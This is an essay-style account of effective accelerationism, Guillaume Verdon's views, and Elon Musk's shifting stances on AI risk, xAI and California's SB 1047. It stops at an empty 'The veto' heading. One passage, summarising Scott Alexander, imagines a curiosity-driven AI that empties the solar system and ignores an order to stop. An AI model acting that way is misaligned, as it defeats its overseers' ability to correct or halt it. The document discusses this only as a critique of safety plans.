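# Elon Musk, Guillaume Verdon and effective accelerationism

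## What effective accelerationism holds, and where Musk stood on AI in 2023

Effective accelerationism, usually written e/acc and pronounced "ee-ack", is a pro-technology movement that began on Twitter in May 2022. Its supporters, the accelerationists, want companies, researchers and hobbyists to develop technology, above all AI, as fast as they can and with little regulation. Their main opponents are safety advocates, who believe advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and so want governments to slow, test or regulate its developers. Much of the dispute is about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects.

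Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who posts as "Beff Jezos", is the movement's best-known founder. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX and bought Twitter in October 2022, had no part in founding it but shares much of its enthusiasm for growth and rockets. Yet in 2023 he was one of the most prominent people asking AI developers to pause, and he started his own AI company that same year.

### Origins

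Four writers known on Twitter as @BasedBeffJezos, @bayeslord, @zestular and @creatine_cycle launched e/acc with a newsletter. Jezos also announced it in a tweet. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* reports that he later admitted the tweet was a bit of a "shitpost". The name is a jab at effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put much of its effort into the dangers of AI. In an early 2023 conversation with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, Verdon recalled that the group had bonded over mocking effective altruists and "decided to troll them a bit" (diyhpl.us, *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, 2023).

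Long before e/acc, the British philosopher Nick Land had used "accelerationism" to mean intensifying capitalism and technology until they transform society, whatever the effect on people. Andreessen told the founders that most accelerationists, on the left or the right, wanted to speed things up to break something, whereas he wanted more growth and technology because he thought the world had stagnated since the 1970s. Verdon replied "Nailed it" when Andreessen asked whether that was e/acc.

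The founders also had a political fear. Bayeslord traced his to *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and summarised the paper as a recommendation for world government and total surveillance. Bostrom's argument is conditional. He asks what it would take to stabilise a world in which some discovery makes mass destruction easy. Verdon spoke more about morale. He had watched talented friends become depressed about AI and wanted to spread optimism virally, as he thought the gloom had spread. Joe Lonsdale, an investor who interviewed him, calls e/acc a "cultural counterforce" to the degrowth and doomer movements. "Doomer" is the accelerationists' dismissive name for people who expect an AI catastrophe.

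Verdon's background is in quantum physics. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, recorded in December 2023 just after Forbes had identified him as Beff Jezos, he described moving from the study of black holes to quantum machine learning, the attempt to run learning algorithms on quantum computers. At the University of Waterloo he helped start TensorFlow Quantum, a software library for quantum machine learning, and he then worked on the subject at Google. He grew impatient with how long the technology would take to develop. A quantum computer must constantly remove noise from its own workings, and he came to think this was too demanding. In 2022 he co-founded Extropic, a start-up designing chips that use the random motion of matter for generative AI instead of suppressing it. Extropic had raised $14.1 million in seed money by the end of 2023. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon*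 (2024) describes part of his aim as keeping artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level abilities, "beyond the control of a single corporation or government". The e/acc movement also advocates this, so his politics and his commercial interest coincide.

### The argument from physics

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Beff Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) sets out the doctrine as a chain of short points. It begins with the physicist Jeremy England's theory of "dissipative adaptation", according to which matter driven by an outside source of energy tends to arrange itself into forms that absorb the energy and give it off as heat. Living things are very good at this. Verdon likes to point out that a person produces far more heat than a rock of similar mass.

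The mathematics behind the theory relates the probability of a process to the probability of its exact reversal:

P(forward) / P(reverse) = exp(Q / kT)

Here Q is the heat released into the surroundings, T their temperature and k Boltzmann's constant. The more heat a process gives off, the less likely it is to run backwards, and the effect is exponential. From this Jezos and bayeslord conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more energy and turns it into more entropy. That conclusion goes well beyond the formula, which only compares the likelihood of a process with that of its reversal. The likelihood of one future relative to another also depends on where things start and how quickly each change can happen.

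*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* then describes evolution as a special case of the principle and intelligence as a faster version, since it lets an organism spot patterns that lead to resources. It describes companies and states as "meta-organisms" made of many people, which compete for money under capitalism. In its account, money flows to whichever of them is useful to civilisation, so capitalism is itself a form of intelligence, an idea the paper credits to Land. It concludes that people should follow the "will of the universe" and help the process along.

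The philosopher Émile Torres, in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, calls England's theory highly speculative and the argument's final step an elementary fallacy, since it derives what ought to happen from what does. A reader commenting on the original post made the same objection by imagining a doctor who refuses to treat a cancer because the patient's nitrogen will benefit the ecosystem. When Fridman expressed doubts about reducing human life to an equation, Verdon answered that thermodynamics is like gravity, which people obey whether or not they believe in it. If so, it is hard to see why a movement is needed. Verdon's answer is that belief in a better future makes people build it. This may well be true, but it is a claim about morale and doesn't depend on physics.

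The post's wording also slips from "life" converting energy into entropy at the start of the chain to "civilisation" converting it into "utility" by the end. A critic would agree that more utility is good but dispute that burning more energy amounts to more utility, and the post contains no argument that it does.

### Measuring progress in watts

Verdon nonetheless treats energy as the best available measure. He told Fridman that effective altruists try to maximise good feelings and minimise suffering, which leads them to worry about farmed shrimp and could eventually justify wiring people up to permanent pleasure. He thinks money is no better because its value changes, whereas physical energy is objective and hard to game.

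Hence the movement's fondness for the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the power they use. A Type I civilisation commands a planet's worth of power, a Type II a star's and a Type III a galaxy's. The astronomer Carl Sagan turned these steps into a continuous scale:

K = (log10 P - 6) / 10

P is power in watts. Humanity uses about 2 x 10^13 watts, which has a base-10 logarithm of 13.3, so K is (13.3 - 6) / 10 = 0.73. Type I (K = 1) is 10^16 watts, or 500 times present use, which would take about 210 years to reach at 3 per cent growth a year. Verdon sets a higher threshold of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, roughly 1.7 x 10^17 watts, or more than 8,000 times present use.

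In another early post, the founders listed four goals, the first of which is "climbing the Kardashev gradient". In the short term, they wrote, this almost certainly means nuclear fission. The other three are policies that favour a growing population and economy, transport between planets and stars, and AGI, which they call the greatest force multiplier in human history. In their view, AI is the means to the other goals, so delaying it would delay them too. Fortune (2023) summarised the resulting ethic as progress "at nearly any cost". Verdon objects to being called reckless because of what he thinks markets can do.

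### Competition in place of regulation

According to a theorem in biology by the statistician Ronald Fisher, a population's average fitness rises at a speed proportional to the variation in fitness within it. The founders Jezos and bayeslord apply this to companies, cultures and AI models, and argue that regulators slow adaptation by reducing variation. They add that no central authority can see enough of a chaotic society to steer it, and that a hierarchy fails badly when someone corrupts the top. Verdon cited Covid, when China relied on one policy while American states tried many and, he said, found a tolerable compromise sooner.

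In the 2023 conversation with Andreessen, he conceded that more variation brings "more potential for downside" as well as upside. This is the crux of the disagreement between accelerationists and safety advocates. Selection works by letting bad variants fail while the rest carry on, which is fine for most products. But if one failed AI system could kill everybody, selection could not continue after that failure, so Fisher's theorem is not reassuring.

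Verdon does not think such a failure likely. Torres quotes him putting the probability of an existential catastrophe from AGI at "zero or near zero". He declined to give Fridman a number, saying that the world is too chaotic for anyone to estimate one and that evolution has biased people towards imagining frightening outcomes. These answers conflict, because a future too chaotic to support a high estimate is also too chaotic to support one near zero. His more specific arguments are better. He expects steady exponential progress, with no sudden leap by a single system, because learning to manipulate matter takes many slow and costly experiments. He also asks doomers to give a probability for each step on the way to extinction, and says that at least one step usually turns out to be very unlikely.

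The danger Verdon does take seriously is concentrated power, above all an alliance of government and a few large AI companies. His remedy is what he calls adversarial equilibrium, in which many competing developers limit one another's power. He wants open-source models to stay close enough behind the leaders that no company dominates the market. He relies on customers for safety, expecting them to avoid unreliable products and create demand for independent auditors, and he thinks whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for the harm it does. Fridman replied that markets suffer from manipulation and poor information. Verdon pointed to free speech, which may help customers choose a chatbot but does little to protect bystanders who never bought one.

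### Musk in 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause development of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not pause, and they also called for auditing, certification and new regulation. The New Atlantis reports that Musk signed the letter, along with more than a thousand others, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

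In April 2023 Musk told the television host Tucker Carlson that AI could destroy civilisation, and proposed a regulator that would first study the industry and then write rules, much as agencies do for aircraft and medicines. In September he told reporters after a closed meeting at the US Senate that AI needed a referee. He repeated the call for a referee in November at the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park.

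Meanwhile, Musk was starting his own AI company, xAI. He incorporated it in Nevada on 9 March, before the pause letter appeared, and announced it in July. Its declared purpose was to understand the true nature of the universe. Musk said he would have preferred a pause but did not think one realistic, and that he wanted an alternative to Google and to OpenAI, which he had co-founded and left. He also argued that making an AI as curious as possible would make it safe, because it would want to keep humanity around if a universe with people in it is more interesting than one without. This is a weak safety plan, because being interested in something does not mean treating it well, as biologists' research on mice shows.

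Musk's distrust of Google went back to a quarrel with Larry Page, its co-founder and once a close friend. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk places the argument at a birthday party in 2013, while the New York Times dates it to 2015. In Isaacson's telling, Musk warned that AI might replace humans, and Page asked why that would matter, since machines that surpassed people in intelligence and even consciousness would simply be the next stage of evolution. Page called Musk a "specieist", someone who unfairly prefers his own species, and Musk admitted to being pro-human. The story comes mostly from Musk's side, and he has since cited the exchange as a reason for helping to found OpenAI.

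Late in 2023 Musk was also dividing the world into "humanists" and "extinctionists". By "extinctionists" he chiefly meant people who want fewer humans, rather than people like Page. His example on Joe Rogan's podcast in October was the founder of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, an environmentalist who wants people to stop having children. Musk worried that someone with such views might shape an AI. Accelerationists don't fit this description, because they want more humans and have policies for population growth.

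### Musk and the accelerationists compared

Musk and the accelerationists held similar views on growth and space. Both wanted humanity to settle other planets and worried about falling birth rates. Verdon noted the similarity in early 2023, when he told Andreessen that Musk wanted to "accelerate to the stars" and had realized that he must fix the culture first. Their reasons for expanding into space differed a little. Musk presents a Mars colony as insurance in case something happens to the Earth, whereas Jezos and bayeslord want to expand because most of the universe's free energy lies beyond it.

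Musk and Verdon disagreed about existential risk. Musk saw AI itself as the danger, while Verdon worried about whoever might monopolise it. Musk also feared that a single company would control the technology, but Verdon put the risk of extinction near zero and so had no reason to sign a letter asking for a pause, as Musk had. They were similarly divided on regulation. Musk wanted a regulator to act as referee, while Verdon trusted liability and competition, and in 2024 they disagreed openly over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill.

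The founders of e/acc have given mixed answers about whether it matters if machines replace humans. In their 2022 post, they declare "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". Jezos counts himself among the movement's "post-humanists" and holds that consciousness must move to non-biological forms to reach the stars. The founders compare attachment to the human form with the old belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. They dismiss the fear that unconscious machines might inherit the universe, arguing, without evidence, that such "zombies" would lose out to conscious rivals.

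Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI risk, argued in *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* (2023) that Verdon supports actions he himself thinks likely to kill everyone, and regards that outcome as good. Mowshowitz added that only about 15 per cent of people who use the e/acc label say they agree. Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023, said in a remark quoted in Language Log's *Effective X* that effective altruists and accelerationists are mostly the same people and disagree only about whether wiping out humanity is a problem.

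Several readers told Mowshowitz that he had Verdon wrong, and there is reasonable evidence for their view. One described e/acc as a belief in "alignment by default", meaning that its supporters expect markets to produce AI that serves people and so do not think they are choosing extinction. Bayeslord had written that he never wanted to see another tweet claiming that e/acc opposed work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, and he called reliability engineering valuable. Verdon told Fridman that humans will most likely augment themselves with AI, and that people will breed helpful systems much as they bred dogs from wolves. These statements do not retract the post-human passages, because the founders predict that humans will be part of the future but decline to say that it would be a disaster if they were not.

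In Isaacson's account of the birthday argument, Page's position closely resembles the 2022 post, and Musk took the other side. This disagreement is easy to miss because Musk speaks of preserving "the light of consciousness", and Jezos and bayeslord use the same phrase for something that must leave biology behind. Musk's own position is also not entirely consistent, as Truthdig notes that he has promoted Bostrom's vision of space colonies full of digital people.

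## 2023: Musk's praise, the unmasking of "Beff Jezos" and Verdon's account of Musk

Musk's reported contact with Verdon in 2023 was slight. On 1 December Forbes reported that Musk had answered Jezos's memes with three fire emojis, a common way of praising something online. The emojis show only that he liked the memes. Musk often posts in this style. Morris (2023) found in *Elon Musk is enjoying changing the subject to OpenAI’s implosion* that most of Musk's posts about one news story that November consisted of a laughing emoji.

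Verdon's praise for Musk went much further. By 28 December he had written, as Jezos, "Elon is the reason I am personally a techno-optimist". This is good evidence of what inspired Verdon, but it doesn't show what Musk thought of e/acc or that Verdon took his views on AI from Musk. The two men reacted very differently to the biggest AI story of the year.

### Altman's dismissal from OpenAI

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and gave only vague reasons. The non-profit board controlled OpenAI's for-profit arm and could remove its chief executive if, for instance, it thought he was selling dangerous AI too soon. Many people in Silicon Valley assumed this was why it had dismissed Altman. Investors led by Microsoft pressed for his return, and he had his job back within days.

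Accelerationists saw Altman's dismissal as an attack by their opponents. Andreessen posted "E/acc!" on the Saturday. Lichtenberg (2023), in *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*, quotes Jezos on doomers and effective altruists: "Infiltrate. Subvert. Co-opt." Jezos wrote that this had always been their plan and that nobody would trust them again, and he advised his followers to keep their own boards "e/acc-friendly". David Sacks, an investor and ally of Musk, wanted Altman reinstated and the non-profit turned into an ordinary company. He thought Musk should get shares in it for the $40 million or more Musk had put in at the start.

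Musk defended Ilya Sutskever, one of the people Jezos was attacking. Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member, and had told Altman of the board's decision. Musk had helped recruit Sutskever in 2015. On 19 November Musk wrote that he was "very worried", and that Sutskever had a good moral compass and would not have acted so drastically unless he felt he had to. The next day he added that all the money in the world would not matter "if AI goes wrong". The Tribune quotes him as saying that the public needed to know the board's reasons, because a problem with AI safety "would affect all of Earth". Lichtenberg, a journalist, wrote that weekend that Musk "surprisingly leads" the doomers, and Musk's posts from those days do read more like a safety advocate's than an accelerationist's.

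Musk was not a neutral observer, however, since he had left OpenAI's board in 2018 after a power struggle and now ran a competitor. He expressed worry but also joked that Altman would have to use Microsoft Teams, and that Clippy, Microsoft's old cartoon assistant, "might paperclip us all". The second joke refers to a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips turns the whole world into them. On 20 November he announced that xAI was "burning the 4am oil", so his alarm about OpenAI evidently did not lead him to slow his own company. Fortune (2023) reported that by 9 December he was suggesting that Sutskever should join xAI or Tesla.

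After Altman's return, even Andreessen asked "what did Ilya see?" Musk replied a few hours later that something had scared Sutskever enough to want Altman gone (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk warns ‘something scared’ OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever*). Reuters had just reported that OpenAI researchers had written to the board about a new system that some of them thought could threaten humanity. But Helen Toner, one of the directors who had removed Altman, told the Wall Street Journal that the decision "wasn't about AI safety" and came from a lack of trust. If she was right, Jezos was wrong to see a doomer plot, and Musk was wrong to suspect a frightening discovery, though he had hedged with an "if".

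### The unmasking

Two weeks after Altman's dismissal, Forbes identified Verdon as Beff Jezos in an article by Emily Baker-White. Audio specialists at the University of Colorado Denver had confirmed that Verdon's voice matched Jezos's. Verdon told the Lex Fridman Podcast that the journalists had also searched company filings and his private Facebook account. They contacted his investors, who warned him the story was coming. Feeling cornered, he confirmed that he was Jezos and disclosed details of Extropic sooner than he had planned. The next day, according to The New Atlantis, he posted a photograph of himself under his real name.

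Forbes said the article was in the public interest. Pirate Wires, a pro-technology publication, ridiculed this claim because Verdon ran an early-stage start-up, had about 50,000 followers and held "so little influence or power". It argued that the real targets were two supporters of e/acc, Andreessen and Garry Tan, the head of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator. Verdon's own case for anonymity somewhat undermines Pirate Wires's argument. He told Fridman that many AI executives "really cared what our community thought" about their plans, and if so, the public had some interest in knowing who led that community. His stronger complaint was that anyone who wanted to silence him now knew where to apply pressure, and the journalists had already approached his company's funders.

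In his account of the unmasking, Verdon mentioned Musk only as the owner of X, formerly Twitter. He credited Musk with preserving free speech there, but did not describe any comment or message of support from him.

### Billionaires as investors in the future

The interview with Fridman came out on 29 December. Before Musk's views on AI came up, Verdon defended billionaires in general, using Musk and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, as his main examples. Most companies plan for the next quarter or the next few years, he said, but a rich person who wants to leave a legacy can plan for decades or centuries. Musk was spending his money on reaching Mars. Bezos wanted to move industry off the Earth and build O'Neill cylinders, large space habitats with artificial gravity.

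Verdon compared this to "proof of stake voting", a system used by some cryptocurrencies in which people who put up more of the currency get more say over the shared record of transactions. In his analogy, people who invest well earn more money to invest, so capital ends up with those who have shown they can use it. Politicians, he said, win office because they "speak the best on TV". He also preferred founding companies to lobbying or starting non-profits, which stop working when donations run out. On climate change, he contrasted people who want to manage their way out of the crisis with Musk, who built a profitable company to innovate his way out.

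Mollman (2023), in *Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk are shaping our future in outer space*, notes that some people are unhappy that two of the world's richest men hold so much power over the future. Verdon answered that many critics of billionaires have a "victim mindset" and underestimate what they could do themselves. This doesn't address the problem. A fortune shows that its owner once supplied something people would pay for, perhaps with some luck, but not that he will choose well for people who are not his customers. Verdon's argument is also hard to reconcile with his adversarial equilibrium, because a system that keeps giving the most capital to those who already have it tends to concentrate power.

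### Judging Musk by his actions

Fridman then asked Verdon whether it was a contradiction to celebrate Musk, who had long warned of existential risk from AI. "It is somewhat," Verdon answered, saying that Musk opposes regulation in many fields but supports it for AI.

He said he still admired Musk because, in his account, Musk had seen that OpenAI might corner the market and so control the "cultural priors" of language models, meaning the assumptions about society that their makers build in. Verdon argued that as people come to treat these models as a source of truth, whoever controls them can shape what people believe, much as the owner of a social network can by deciding which posts spread. He said Musk had therefore set out to make a competitor. Verdon called himself and Musk "very aligned" on this point because he thought a good future depended on an adversarial equilibrium among AI companies.

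Verdon then said he would love to talk to Musk to understand his thinking about how to advance AI, which suggests that the two had not yet discussed the subject at any length. He also said Musk was hedging his bets with Neuralink, his brain-implant company, by building the technology for people to merge with AI if he could not stop it. Verdon concluded that people should "look at the actions, not just the words."

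Fridman suggested that fear of catastrophe might work like a deadline and spur people to build AI that shares human aims. Verdon agreed that some anxiety was good. He was "all for" xAI because he wanted the free market to produce reliable AI and believed Musk was trying to build it. He objected to government control of open-source models, citing President Biden's executive order of October 2023. He said the order would make everybody register their chips, but its reporting rules covered only developers of the very largest models and owners of very large computing clusters.

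Some evidence supports Verdon's explanation of why Musk founded xAI. Musk had helped to start OpenAI in 2015 as a counterweight to Google, which had bought the AI company DeepMind the year before, and later complained that Microsoft effectively controlled OpenAI. xAI was another such counterweight. Musk also shared the worry about cultural priors. In a July 2023 Twitter conversation, quoted in the blogger Scott Alexander's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), he said that anyone who tries to program morality into an AI has to ask "whose morality".

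But in the same conversation, Musk gave a different reason for founding xAI. He had been "somewhat reluctant to do anything in this space" because he worried about the power of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. He planned to build a curious AI as a fallback because he could not get a pause in AI development. Shin (2023), in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*, reported the new company as a safety project, founded in the belief that a smarter AI would be less likely to wipe people out. Both an accelerationist and a worried man who expects others to build AI anyway might start a laboratory, so the founding of xAI doesn't show which of them Musk is.

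Neuralink is weaker evidence for Verdon's reading. A hedge only makes sense for someone who believes in the risk, and Verdon's phrase "if he can't stop the progress of AI" implies that Musk would like to stop it.

Musk had also acted in support of regulation, by signing the pause letter and pressing senators for a regulator, but Verdon set this aside as an exception. He was less forgiving of others who asked for regulation. Minutes later he told Fridman that safety is "the perfect cover for centralization of power", and he had earlier accused established AI companies of backing rules that would protect them from competitors. He might have been equally suspicious of Musk for the same reason, since Musk incorporated xAI in the same month as the letter.

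Verdon could fairly reply that signing a letter is easy, while hiring researchers and buying chips is expensive. Nearly all of Musk's expensive decisions about AI in 2023 helped to build it. Support for a binding law that would restrict xAI along with its rivals would be a better test of his sincerity, but Musk did not face that choice that year.

### How safety advocates read Musk

Musk puzzled safety advocates as much as he did Fridman. In April 2023, when news of his planned AI company reached a forum where many people discuss AI risk, one commenter asked how he could fear extinction and also complain about "woke" chatbots as though the two problems were comparable. Another replied that Musk seemed to be both an accelerationist and a doomer. A third found him more consistent, arguing that he had never said doom was certain and had tried one remedy after another: regulation, Neuralink,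 OpenAI, a moratorium and now a company of his own. Someone else said they would gladly see OpenAI give way to a company whose owner respected the dangers.

Alexander's response in July to the plan for a curious AI was friendly but critical. He was glad that Musk cared about alignment and, like Musk, disliked the idea of imposing one group's morality on a machine. But he thought nobody knew how to give an AI a precise goal such as curiosity. Developers train these systems by rewarding some behaviour and punishing other behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour during training. An AI that explores ruins in Guatemala and the moons of Neptune might seem admirably curious, but if its real goal were to know the position of every atom in the solar system, it could achieve certainty by emptying the solar system. Alexander would rather start with an AI that follows orders.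 Its owner could tell it to be curious and later tell it to stop, whereas an AI built to pursue curiosity above all might ignore the order to stop.

Musk objected to programming morality, arguing that an AI taught to be good also learns what being bad would involve and might flip from one to the other. Alexander saw little evidence for this, noting that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT very hard to reject Nazism and that it had not started praising Hitler.

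Alexander also thought things might go better if many people had AIs that obeyed them and pursued different aims, with governments keeping order much as they do now, than if anyone tried to choose a single goal for the future. This is close to adversarial equilibrium, although he wanted developers to work out how to make AIs obey first. On this point Alexander, a critic worried about AI risk, was closer to Verdon than Musk was, because Musk proposed to choose the goal himself.

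Others doubted that Musk's intentions would make much difference. *What does the launch of x.ai mean for AI Safety?*, a forum post written about a week after Alexander's essay, predicted that xAI would follow the same path as earlier laboratories. It argued that they had begun with promising safety research and then joined a race in which AI's abilities grew faster than anyone's understanding of how to control them. Verdon also expected xAI to add to the competition, but he welcomed it.

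xAI did have a safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, the director of the non-profit Center for AI Safety. Some forum members hoped that one more safety-minded laboratory would be a useful reserve if others failed. Others feared that Hendrycks was lending the field's good name to a company with a poor plan. He replied that without him xAI would probably have had no such adviser.

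## 2024: the California safety bill that divided Musk and Verdon

In August 2024 Musk backed SB 1047, a California bill that would place binding restrictions on xAI along with its rivals, and Verdon opposed it. Musk had not faced a decision about whether to support such a law in 2023. State Senator Scott Wiener had introduced the bill in February, and by the last week of August it needed only its final votes in the legislature and Governor Gavin Newsom's signature.

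### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied only to very large AI models, those trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing power at market prices. The bill also had rules for owners of computing clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations a second. A cluster at that threshold would need about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations at its theoretical maximum speed, and considerably longer in practice.

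From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing threshold but not the $100 million minimum, which was written into the bill and would have risen with inflation. A company that fine-tuned (further trained) another developer's covered model would have become its developer only if it used at least 3 x 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. Otherwise the original developer would have remained responsible.

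The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. They also included harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human supervision, if the same act by a person would be a crime. Other grave harms of comparable severity counted too, but harms from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere did not.

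Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse and write a safety plan. The plan had to explain how the developer would test for dangerous abilities and when it would shut the model down. The developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy under its control. This did not include copies that other people had downloaded and were running themselves.

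The bill required the developer to assess the model before release and record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. It prohibited the developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer would have to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2026, and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. The bill also protected employees who reported dangers.

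The attorney general could see the full safety plan and audit report on request and could sue a developer that broke the law. For a first violation, the maximum fine was 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and for later violations it was 30 per cent. For any covered model, these maximums came to at least $10 million and $30 million. The fines applied only if the violation caused death, injury or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. But the attorney general could ask a court to stop a violation before it did any harm.

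Earlier versions were stricter. Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* (2024) describes how legislators, under industry pressure, removed the criminal penalties and a planned regulator. They also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with the lower standard of "reasonable care". The final bill still created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with one seat for the open-source community, to approve regulations and guidance.

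### Musk's endorsement

On Monday 26 August, two days before the State Assembly passed the bill, Musk posted that California "should probably pass" it. He called this "a tough call" that would upset some people. *Elon Musk backs California’s AI safety bill, citing risk to the public* (Hetzner, 2024) reported that he had advocated regulating AI for more than 20 years, by his own account, just as governments regulate any product or technology that might endanger the public. In a follow-up quoted by Business Insider, he called his support a "bitter pill" but said he was "just being consistent". He also pointed out that the bill would affect xAI, whose team was mainly in Palo Alto.

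Supporters of SB 1047 had good reason to be pleased with Musk's endorsement. Opponents had portrayed the bill as an attempt by nanny-state Democrats to crush progress, and it was hard to describe Musk that way. Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, welcomed the endorsement. He had a stake in the bill, because the California State Senate listed his Center for AI Safety's Action Fund as one of three sponsors.

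According to *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* (Goldman, 2024), Hendrycks played a big role in drafting the bill. xAI paid him $1 a year and he held no shares in it, so he had little to gain financially from helping the company. Critics focused on his investment in Gray Swan AI, which made tools for auditing AI models and might have won business from the new audit rules. He promised to give up the investment and stay on as an unpaid adviser.

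Hendrycks may have helped persuade Musk to support the bill, but Musk had already proposed a regulator on television in April 2023, months before he announced xAI. Musk had also given millions of dollars to the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter and, as Semafor reported, supported SB 1047.

### Was Musk trying to burden his rivals?

A more sceptical explanation is that Musk wanted to slow down OpenAI and Google. Axios suggested that his motives might be complicated, since he had called for a six-month pause while going ahead with his own AI work, often with fewer safeguards than his rivals. He had also sued OpenAI twice by then.

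Musk replied, correctly, that the bill would also have applied to xAI. It contained no exemption that would have helped the company, and Musk had just opened a large computing cluster in Memphis to train bigger models. Moving out of California would not obviously have helped either, because the bill defined a developer by what it trained, not by where it had its offices.

A law that applies to everyone can still hurt some companies more than others. The usual worry is that established companies can afford lawyers and safety staff and newcomers cannot. When OpenAI proposed stricter rules for California in August 2026, a critic told Fortune (2026) that they would create a regulatory "moat" around companies like OpenAI. This argument does not apply well to Musk in 2024, because xAI was itself a newcomer, and if it had fewer safeguards than its competitors, it would have had more work to do to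 comply. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, which would be surprising if the bill protected the leading companies. The smallest companies, which a moat would normally keep out, were exempt because they could not spend $100 million on training.

Musk's endorsement is therefore better evidence of sincerity than his signature on the pause letter, which committed him to nothing. But the endorsement was only a post, hedged with "probably" and published when the bill was already close to passing. Verdon had asked people to judge Musk by his actions, not his words. By that standard, paying for audits and delaying a risky model would have been much stronger evidence, but xAI never had to do either under this bill.

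### Verdon's reply

Verdon answered publicly that a government with hidden control over powerful AI would be scarier than the AI itself. He argued that the bill would invite legal pressure on companies that refused to build back doors giving the authorities secret access. He compared the situation to that of Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging app Telegram, whom French police had arrested a few days earlier.

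SB 1047 did not require back doors. The attorney general could have demanded documents, but the bill gave no official a copy of a model or a way to operate one, and the developer would have controlled the off switch. A court might have ordered a company to stop using or releasing a model, but it would have done so openly, after a lawsuit. A back door would also have been difficult to reconcile with the developer's duty to prevent unauthorised access, including by sophisticated attackers. The full safety plans and audit reports, however, would have been exempt from California's public records law, and the public would have seen only redacted versions.

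Verdon's point about legal pressure is harder to dismiss, because "reasonable care" is a flexible standard. In deciding whether a developer had met it, a court could consider whether its safety plan was worse than those of similar companies. Developers also had to consider guidance from federal bodies. If a federal agency recommended giving the government access to models, and several large companies agreed, an attorney general might argue that a company that refused was being careless. The bill doesn't rule this out. But it would take a federal recommendation, companies willing to follow it, an ambitious attorney general and a sympathetic judge. Verdon asks doomers to give a probability for each step on the way to extinction, and it would be fair to ask the same of him here.

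The comparison with Telegram is weaker. Fortune (2024) reported that French prosecutors suspected Durov of refusing the authorities' requests and of supplying encryption without notifying the state's cybersecurity agency. Some people suspect that France requires this notification so that officials can demand a back door, though the government had repeatedly failed to win a legal right to one. SB 1047 also made companies disclose information to the state. Its closest parallel to the French case was a rule that owners of large computing clusters record the identity, payment details and internet addresses of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. But a company that broke SB 1047 faced a civil lawsuit, whereas Durov faced a criminal investigation.

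Musk evidently saw no conflict between supporting SB 1047 and defending Telegram founder Pavel Durov. On the day Musk endorsed the bill, Hetzner (2024) reported in *Elon Musk calls for release of Telegram founder Pavel Durov* that Musk had come to Durov's defence.

Even if every worry about the text is mistaken, the bill might have set a bad precedent. Once a state could inspect safety plans and sue over dangerous models, later legislators might have asked for more. California would have been an influential place to start, since its policies on issues such as carbon emissions and digital privacy have long affected the rest of the country (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). This concern is reasonable, but it applies to almost any AI law, however mild. To use it against SB 1047 in particular, Verdon would need to show that this bill made back doors more likely than the alternatives did. Those included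 a federal law, which OpenAI said it preferred and which would have involved a more powerful government.

### Liability and open models

The dispute is a little surprising because SB 1047 resembled parts of Verdon's own programme. Both relied on auditors and lawsuits, but the bill made audits compulsory and required precautions before anything had gone wrong.

A bigger difference was over responsibility, because Verdon wanted the person deploying a system to be liable, while SB 1047 placed most of its duties on the company that first trained the model. That company would have to consider what others might do with the model, including fine-tuning it or removing its safeguards. This matters most for open models, which anyone can download and change. Developers cannot take back a model once they publish it, so they might decide not to publish at all. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist,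 wrote that SB 1047 would "essentially kill open source AI".

That was an exaggeration, because small developers were exempt and large ones could still publish a model unless it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. But Verdon relies on open models to stop a few companies from dominating the market, and only large developers can afford to train the most capable ones. If the bill had made those developers more reluctant to publish, it would have weakened his adversarial equilibrium even without a back door. This is a better objection than the comparison with Telegram. A safety advocate would answer that a model that could help someone kill thousands of people should not be available to download, even if withholding it makes the market less competitive.

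Verdon's company, Extropic, had less at stake than Musk's because it was a small start-up far below the $100 million threshold. Not all accelerationists agreed with Verdon. Aidan McLau, a self-described accelerationist who founded the start-up Topology AI, supported the bill. He compared it to seat belts and driving licences, which he thought had made a ban on cars less likely.

### The veto

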